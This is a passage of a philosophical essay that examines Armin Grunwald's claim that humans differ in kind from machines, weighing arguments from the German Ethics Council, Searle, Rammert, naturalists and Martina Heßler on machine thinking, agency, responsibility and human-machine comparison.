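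The reply is sound. Grunwald should welcome it, because on the 2005 concept one true description of a thing does not rule out others. But it only blocks an inference and gives no reason to believe that any particular machine thinks. The simplicity of neurons doesn't show, for example, that a pocket calculator thinks.

One therefore needs an argument against functionalism itself, which Grunwald's chapter does not give. Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), the German Ethics Council's opinion that he helped to draft, contains several. One comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who accepts that mental states have functions but argues that it also feels a certain way to have them. We can learn how a bat finds its way by echoes without learning what this is like for the bat. This is a serious objection to functionalism, but it doesn't help much with machines, because it implies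 that we can't tell from outward behaviour whether a machine has experiences. The Council says that this also limits how well we can judge the mental states of other living beings.

The Council also uses John Searle's Chinese room. In its version, a person in a closed room receives numbered questions in Chinese, looks up each number in a table and passes out the prepared answer. The answers are good, but neither the person nor the room as a whole knows Chinese. Whoever wrote the instructions must know it.

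This argument works against a table of prepared answers but less well against a language model, because nobody wrote the model's answers in advance, and engineers who know no Chinese can train a model that answers in Chinese. Searle's original 1980 version, in which the person follows rules for handling symbols, is harder to rebut. Critics have replied that the person, the rules and the paper together might understand Chinese, and philosophers still disagree about this.

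The Council's remaining argument is that human reason depends on a living body, the senses and life with others. The Council adds that AI systems, at least those available so far, do not grasp meaning, have no intentions and cannot refer to a world outside language. This may well have been true in 2023. But anyone who argues this way has to check each new system, which a difference in kind was supposed to make unnecessary.

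### Action and responsibility

A machine without an inner life might still act in a weaker sense. The sociologist Werner Rammert, in work with Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, argues that agency comes in degrees and that people and things share it. At the lowest level, something has agency if it makes a difference to what happens. At the next level, it must also be able to behave in more than one way, and at the highest it has intentions and can explain what it does. When an airliner lands in fog, for instance, the pilots, the autopilot and the radio beacons all contribute, and it seems arbitrary to credit only the pilots.

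Ropohl objects to Rammert giving technology an agency of its own, because engineers can only build partial functions of human action into things. An autopilot, for example, holds a course but does not decide where to fly. Ropohl attacks the concept of reflection in the same essay, so one can reject machine agency without accepting Grunwald's account of technology. Rammert could reply that a partial function is what he means by a low degree of agency. Machines have also taken on larger functions since 2010. Some programs now break a broad instruction into steps and choose their own tools, though they still start from somebody's instruction.

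The Council cites Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer from this debate when it grants that machines can change the world and deal flexibly with demanding situations. But it reserves "action" in the narrow sense for behaviour that is purposeful, intentional and under control. It concludes only that machines cannot act in this sense if they have no intentions. Its stated reasons for keeping the narrow sense are largely practical. It wants to avoid multiplying the number of supposed actors and to keep the concepts distinct.

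According to the Deutscher Ethikrat (German Ethics Council), only natural persons who can act are able to bear moral responsibility. It concedes that a machine that could act in the full sense could bear responsibility too, and that people would then have to regard it as a person. The Council considers it inappropriate to regard machines as persons, both now and in view of any development it can foresee. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, then the Council's vice-chair, said in its press release (2023), "Artificial intelligence cannot substitute human intelligence, responsibility, or judgment."

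The people behind the system therefore remain responsible. The Council admits that it is often hard to determine who bears how much responsibility, because developers, managers, users and regulators all play a part.

This is a better ground for Grunwald's objection than the categorial difference, because it holds whether or not machines think. When a bank clerk tells a loan applicant that "the algorithm decided", that may be accurate, but people still chose the criteria and put the software into use, and the applicant needs to know who can change the result.

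## Whether humans can be described as machines

Grunwald also objects to the reverse habit of describing people as if they were machines. In *Soziale Roboter*, he illustrates the current technomorphic self-image, in which people understand themselves on the model of machines, by redescribing a person as a "computer on two legs". The person takes in data through sensors (formerly sense organs) and sends it along data lines (nerves) to a central computer (the brain). There, algorithms evaluate the data (thinking) and compare it with the contents of the hard disk (memory). The result travels along the data lines to the actuators (muscles), which carry out a suitable action. Grunwald says he does not mean this as satire. He finds such language in many technical professions and parts of medicine, and increasingly in everyday speech.

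Grunwald thinks people picture themselves partly in terms of the science and technology of their time. René Descartes, in a treatise written around 1633, interpreted the bodies of humans and animals as automata, and compared the nerves to the pipes that worked the moving figures in royal fountains. He made an exception for the soul, which he thought only humans had. Julien Offray de La Mettrie dropped this exception in *L'Homme-Machine* (1748). According to Grunwald, the natural sciences gradually eliminated the soul, and with it the difference in kind between humans and animals, leaving only differences in complexity. The present vocabulary comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and later from the computer.

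Liggieri and Tamborini write in *Das produktiv-problematische Wechselverhältnis von Organismus und Technik* that people have described the human being as a machine since antiquity, though always as an organism too. This makes the digital version of the description a little less alarming, since people have long kept other pictures of themselves alongside the machine.

### The model and what it models

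Grunwald says machine models of humans are very useful in medicine but, following the philosopher Peter Janich, considers it a mistake to equate a model with the thing it models. In his view, a researcher may model the brain as a calculating machine. He objects when people hold that the brain *is* one, and when this view spreads and displaces other descriptions, such as that of humans as social beings.

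Describing part of a person as a machine can be harmless, as with a hearing implant. Its designers treat the inner ear as a device that turns sound into electrical pulses, because the implant has to take over that job, but they need not think that the patient is a machine. Distinguishing between using a machine as a model and believing that a person is one also helps in research. A hard disk returns exactly what was saved on it, whereas people partly reconstruct what they remember and often get details wrong. Psychologists who use the disk only as a model can respond to this mismatch by looking for a better model, but anyone who thinks that memory is a disk will be tempted to call the mismatch a fault in human memory.

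But equating is not always a mistake. We say that the heart is a pump, not just that it resembles one, because it does what pumps do. Many cognitive scientists believe that the brain literally computes. They may be wrong, but they have not confused a model with its object, so Janich's distinction does not refute them. It is a stronger objection to the further claim that a person is nothing but a computer. Grunwald could even accept that the brain computes, because under the 2005 concept one true description does not rule out others.

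### From implants to algorithms

In 2007 Grunwald and Julliard asked in the journal *NanoEthics* whether nanotechnology was leading people to understand themselves as technology. They thought the answer depended on how people think and talk about themselves and on the consequences they draw, rather than on surgical implants or laboratory attempts to connect nerves to electronics. By this standard, people may become more technical by regarding themselves as data processors, even without an implant, but not simply by having a pacemaker fitted.

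This is convincing for pacemakers but less so for brain implants. Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, can change a patient's mood or make them impulsive, and these effects matter however anyone describes them. Mitscherlich-Schönherr (2021), in *Das Gelingen der künstlichen Natürlichkeit*, warns against reducing human life to social practices and images, as if one could infer that a person is dead because others bury and mourn them. Grunwald does not go that far, but an approach that looks for the change mainly in language may overlook changes in the body.

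Grunwald discussed the implants themselves that November in *Wir sind die Roboter* ("We are the robots"), a lecture at the Heinrich Böll Foundation in Berlin (Grunwald, 2007). He took up a 2002 study from the US National Science Foundation. According to the study, nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would converge and improve human performance. He told the audience that his first reading of it had left him agitated and indignant for days.

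Grunwald gave the example of an artificial eye. Engineers who built one as good as the natural eye would patent it, call it version 1.0, and soon start on version 2.0, perhaps with night vision. Describing an eye technically, by its sharpness and the wavelengths it detects, already defines what a better eye would be. Grunwald worried that ordinary human abilities would come to look like a deficit, and that people who declined an upgrade might be at a disadvantage in some occupations. Doctors would become body designers, and the idea of healing would disappear, because nobody is ever simply healthy if there is always a next version.

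Even so, he left the question of enhancement open. People have adapted the world to their needs with farms and roads, and he did not find it obvious that they should stop at their own bodies. He asked whether refusing all change would turn the human being into a museum piece, and invited indignant listeners to give their arguments. He also granted that enhancement would be "in a certain way" an emancipatory achievement, because it would free people from natural constraints. He said there were hardly any answers yet about whether it would make humans technical, and that people had time to think because the technology was still years away.

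The 2019 Munich lecture is much sharper in tone, but Grunwald's position on enhancement had changed less. He still counts implants as means and criticizes transhumanists who make enhancement a duty. His opponents had changed more. By 2019 he was arguing mainly against people who wanted to replace humans rather than upgrade them, and he thought their case depended on seeing humans as machines.

### "Who is better?"

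Stories about digital teachers and judges usually begin by comparing a moody, tired and biased human judge with a program that has access to every file and cannot be bribed. Grunwald admits that people often fail, but the stories compare people as they are with machines as their promoters imagine them. The historian of technology Martina Heßler (2025), in *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum*, collects similar claims, such as a Japanese hotel owner's praise for the unbeatable manners of his reception robot. Chris Urmson, who once led the development of Google's self-driving cars, called humans the last "bug" in the system. Such uneven comparisons are easy to correct by testing actual machines.

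Grunwald's own objection would apply even if the test were fair. He argues that asking whether humans or algorithms are better puts both on the same level, like two cars in a card game that ranks them by speed and horsepower. In his view, this works only if we already regard the human as a digital machine, and a human regarded that way loses even to a pocket calculator. He concedes that programs may one day win every comparison of this kind, but argues that such comparisons cannot show that humans do not differ in kind from technology, because they already assume it.

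This claim is too strong if it applies to every comparison. A runner can race a horse without anyone treating either as a machine. If a hospital gives the same thousand X-rays to its radiologists and to a program, and counts the tumours each misses, it needs a common measure for that task but not a theory of what radiologists are. The result may matter a great deal to patients.

The argument does succeed against people who conclude that humans are obsolete. They must also assume that a list of performances covers everything that matters about a person, as it more or less does for a car. Grunwald comes close to this version of the argument when he asks how exhaustive the comparison is and how far its conclusions reach. The hospital might reasonably decide that it needs fewer radiologists, since a job is a means to an end and a program may serve that end better. This could be very bad for the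 radiologists, but it doesn't imply that they are machines or that they no longer matter.

### Judging a case, debating justice, love

Grunwald holds that the non-technical part of being human is the part where comparing the performance of humans and machines makes no sense. He says an automatic judge would miss the essence of law, which is carefully weighing an individual case rather than executing rules. Nor, in his view, can digital technology debate what justice or sustainability means, imagine utopias, or understand people with empathy. He adds love, trust, solidarity and poetry to these examples.

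If these are claims about outputs, several of them are now false. Language models write poems and utopias, argue for and against rival ideas of justice, and draft judgments that respond to the details of a case. They draft these judgments without working through a list of legal rules, which the example of the judge assumes a machine would do. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, cautiously define AI as the simulation of behaviour that people usually associate with human intelligence. This definition doesn't limit which behaviour a system might produce, and it leaves open whether the system understands any of it.

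Grunwald therefore needs to mean something other than outputs. If he means understanding, his examples depend on the unsettled dispute about whether machines can think. His argument is stronger if he means accountability, as it was with the bank's loan decision. A judge can face prosecution if she deliberately bends the law. If a program writes the same judgment, somebody still has to answer for it, however good the text is.

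Love is a different case because it matters who cares for whom. Hackel and Schöppner's *Vorwort*, the preface to a volume that includes a chapter by Grunwald, discusses the film *Ich bin dein Mensch* (2021). In it, a scientist called Alma tries out Tom, a humanoid robot programmed to make her happy. He tidies her flat and prepares a bath with roses, but this doesn't make her happy, because she knows that the attention comes from algorithms, not affection. The film is fiction and can't settle what machines feel, but it shows why ranking partners by the services they provide would miss what Alma wants.

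The argument is much weaker for utopias. A reader can judge whether a sketch of a future society is original or workable without knowing who wrote it, and might well prefer one written by a machine. Poetry probably falls in between, since some readers care a lot whether a poem about grief comes from someone who has grieved.

### The naturalist's case

Naturalists hold that humans belong wholly to nature and that science can in principle explain what they do. La Mettrie pointed out that illness, opium and hunger change people's thoughts. Since then, researchers have found that damage to particular brain areas can destroy the ability to speak or recognise faces and that anaesthetics switch off consciousness, and nobody has found a process in the body that requires a non-physical cause. Naturalists infer from this evidence that humans are complex causal systems, so they can reject Grunwald's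 charge that they presuppose it.

Naturalism also gives a reason to expect that machines could match human abilities. Mitscherlich-Schönherr reports that the experts at a German Ethics Council hearing all expected this to happen, although they admitted they did not know how to build such a machine. She sees the influence of transhumanism in their confidence. But a naturalist can argue that brains are physical systems with these abilities, so physical systems can have them.

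Grunwald could accept much of the naturalist view that humans are complex causal systems without concluding that they are machines. A thunderstorm is also a complex causal system, but on his account of technology it isn't a machine, because nobody made it to serve a purpose. He would still have to reject the claim that the causal description of humans is the only one worth having.

Here he could argue that science itself depends on another description. A neuroscientist who publishes a result claims that the evidence supports it. We could not tell whether she was right just from a complete record of what her neurons did as she wrote the article. Hackel and Schöppner make the related point that people who deny human autonomy still claim it when they identify problems and decide how to solve them. This is a good reason to think we cannot give up talking about reasons, though many naturalists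 never wanted to. It doesn't show that reasoning involves anything beyond the brain and its surroundings.

### Heßler's objection

Heßler (2015) objects to the whole contest between humans and machines, including attempts to defend the human side. In *Recht unzureichend konstruiert* ("Rather inadequately constructed"), Heßler traces how the standard of comparison has changed. In the Bible, people were measured against God. Johann Gottfried Herder in the eighteenth century and Arnold Gehlen in the twentieth measured them against animals, and from the nineteenth century onwards people increasingly measured themselves against machines. The title comes from the automation engineer John Diebold, who described humans this way in the 1950s with regard to industrial tasks. Heßler argues that human tiredness and emotion count as defects only because people are measured against machines.

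Grunwald would agree so far. But Heßler adds that the defenders of humanity accept the same standard when they identify the truly human with whatever machines cannot yet do. What counts as human then shrinks as machines improve. Her own 2015 essay contains an example. She wrote that computers could produce only standardised texts, and that the complexity of a human conversation would drive them to despair if they could despair. She offered this as a thought experiment to show how absurd the comparison is. By 2026, computers were holding such conversations every day.

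According to Hackel and Schöppner, Heßler considers both themes, the inferior human and the protected remainder, unproductive. She prefers to study how people and technology already work together, as when a football referee uses goal-line technology. Her 2025 book gives an older example, human factors research, which began in the United States during the Second World War. These researchers still considered people prone to error, but they also found that machines had become too complex for their operators and that designers had to simplify them.

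In the same book, Heßler mentions Grunwald among those who defend humans, and she criticises such defences for setting people and machines rigidly against each other. Her criticism has some merit. Grunwald calls the question of what is non-technical in humans the central challenge of digitalization, and this question defines humans by contrast with technology. He also says that a contest between humans and machines makes no sense, yet he enters it by ending *Der unterlegene Mensch* with a chapter called "The superior human".

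Grunwald's best reply is that accountability belongs to a role and is not just an ability that machines still lack. The goal-line system is better than any referee at detecting whether the ball has crossed the line, but the referee still awards the goal and answers for the decision. Better cameras would not change that division of roles. A change in the rules could, but somebody would then have to answer for the new rules.

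Heßler could accept this, since she agrees that it matters what people hand over to machines. She has chosen to write the history of the comparison between humans and machines, so she doesn't have to make it herself. Grunwald advises a parliament, and members deciding whether a program may rule on asylum claims can hardly avoid comparing it with the officials who rule on them now.
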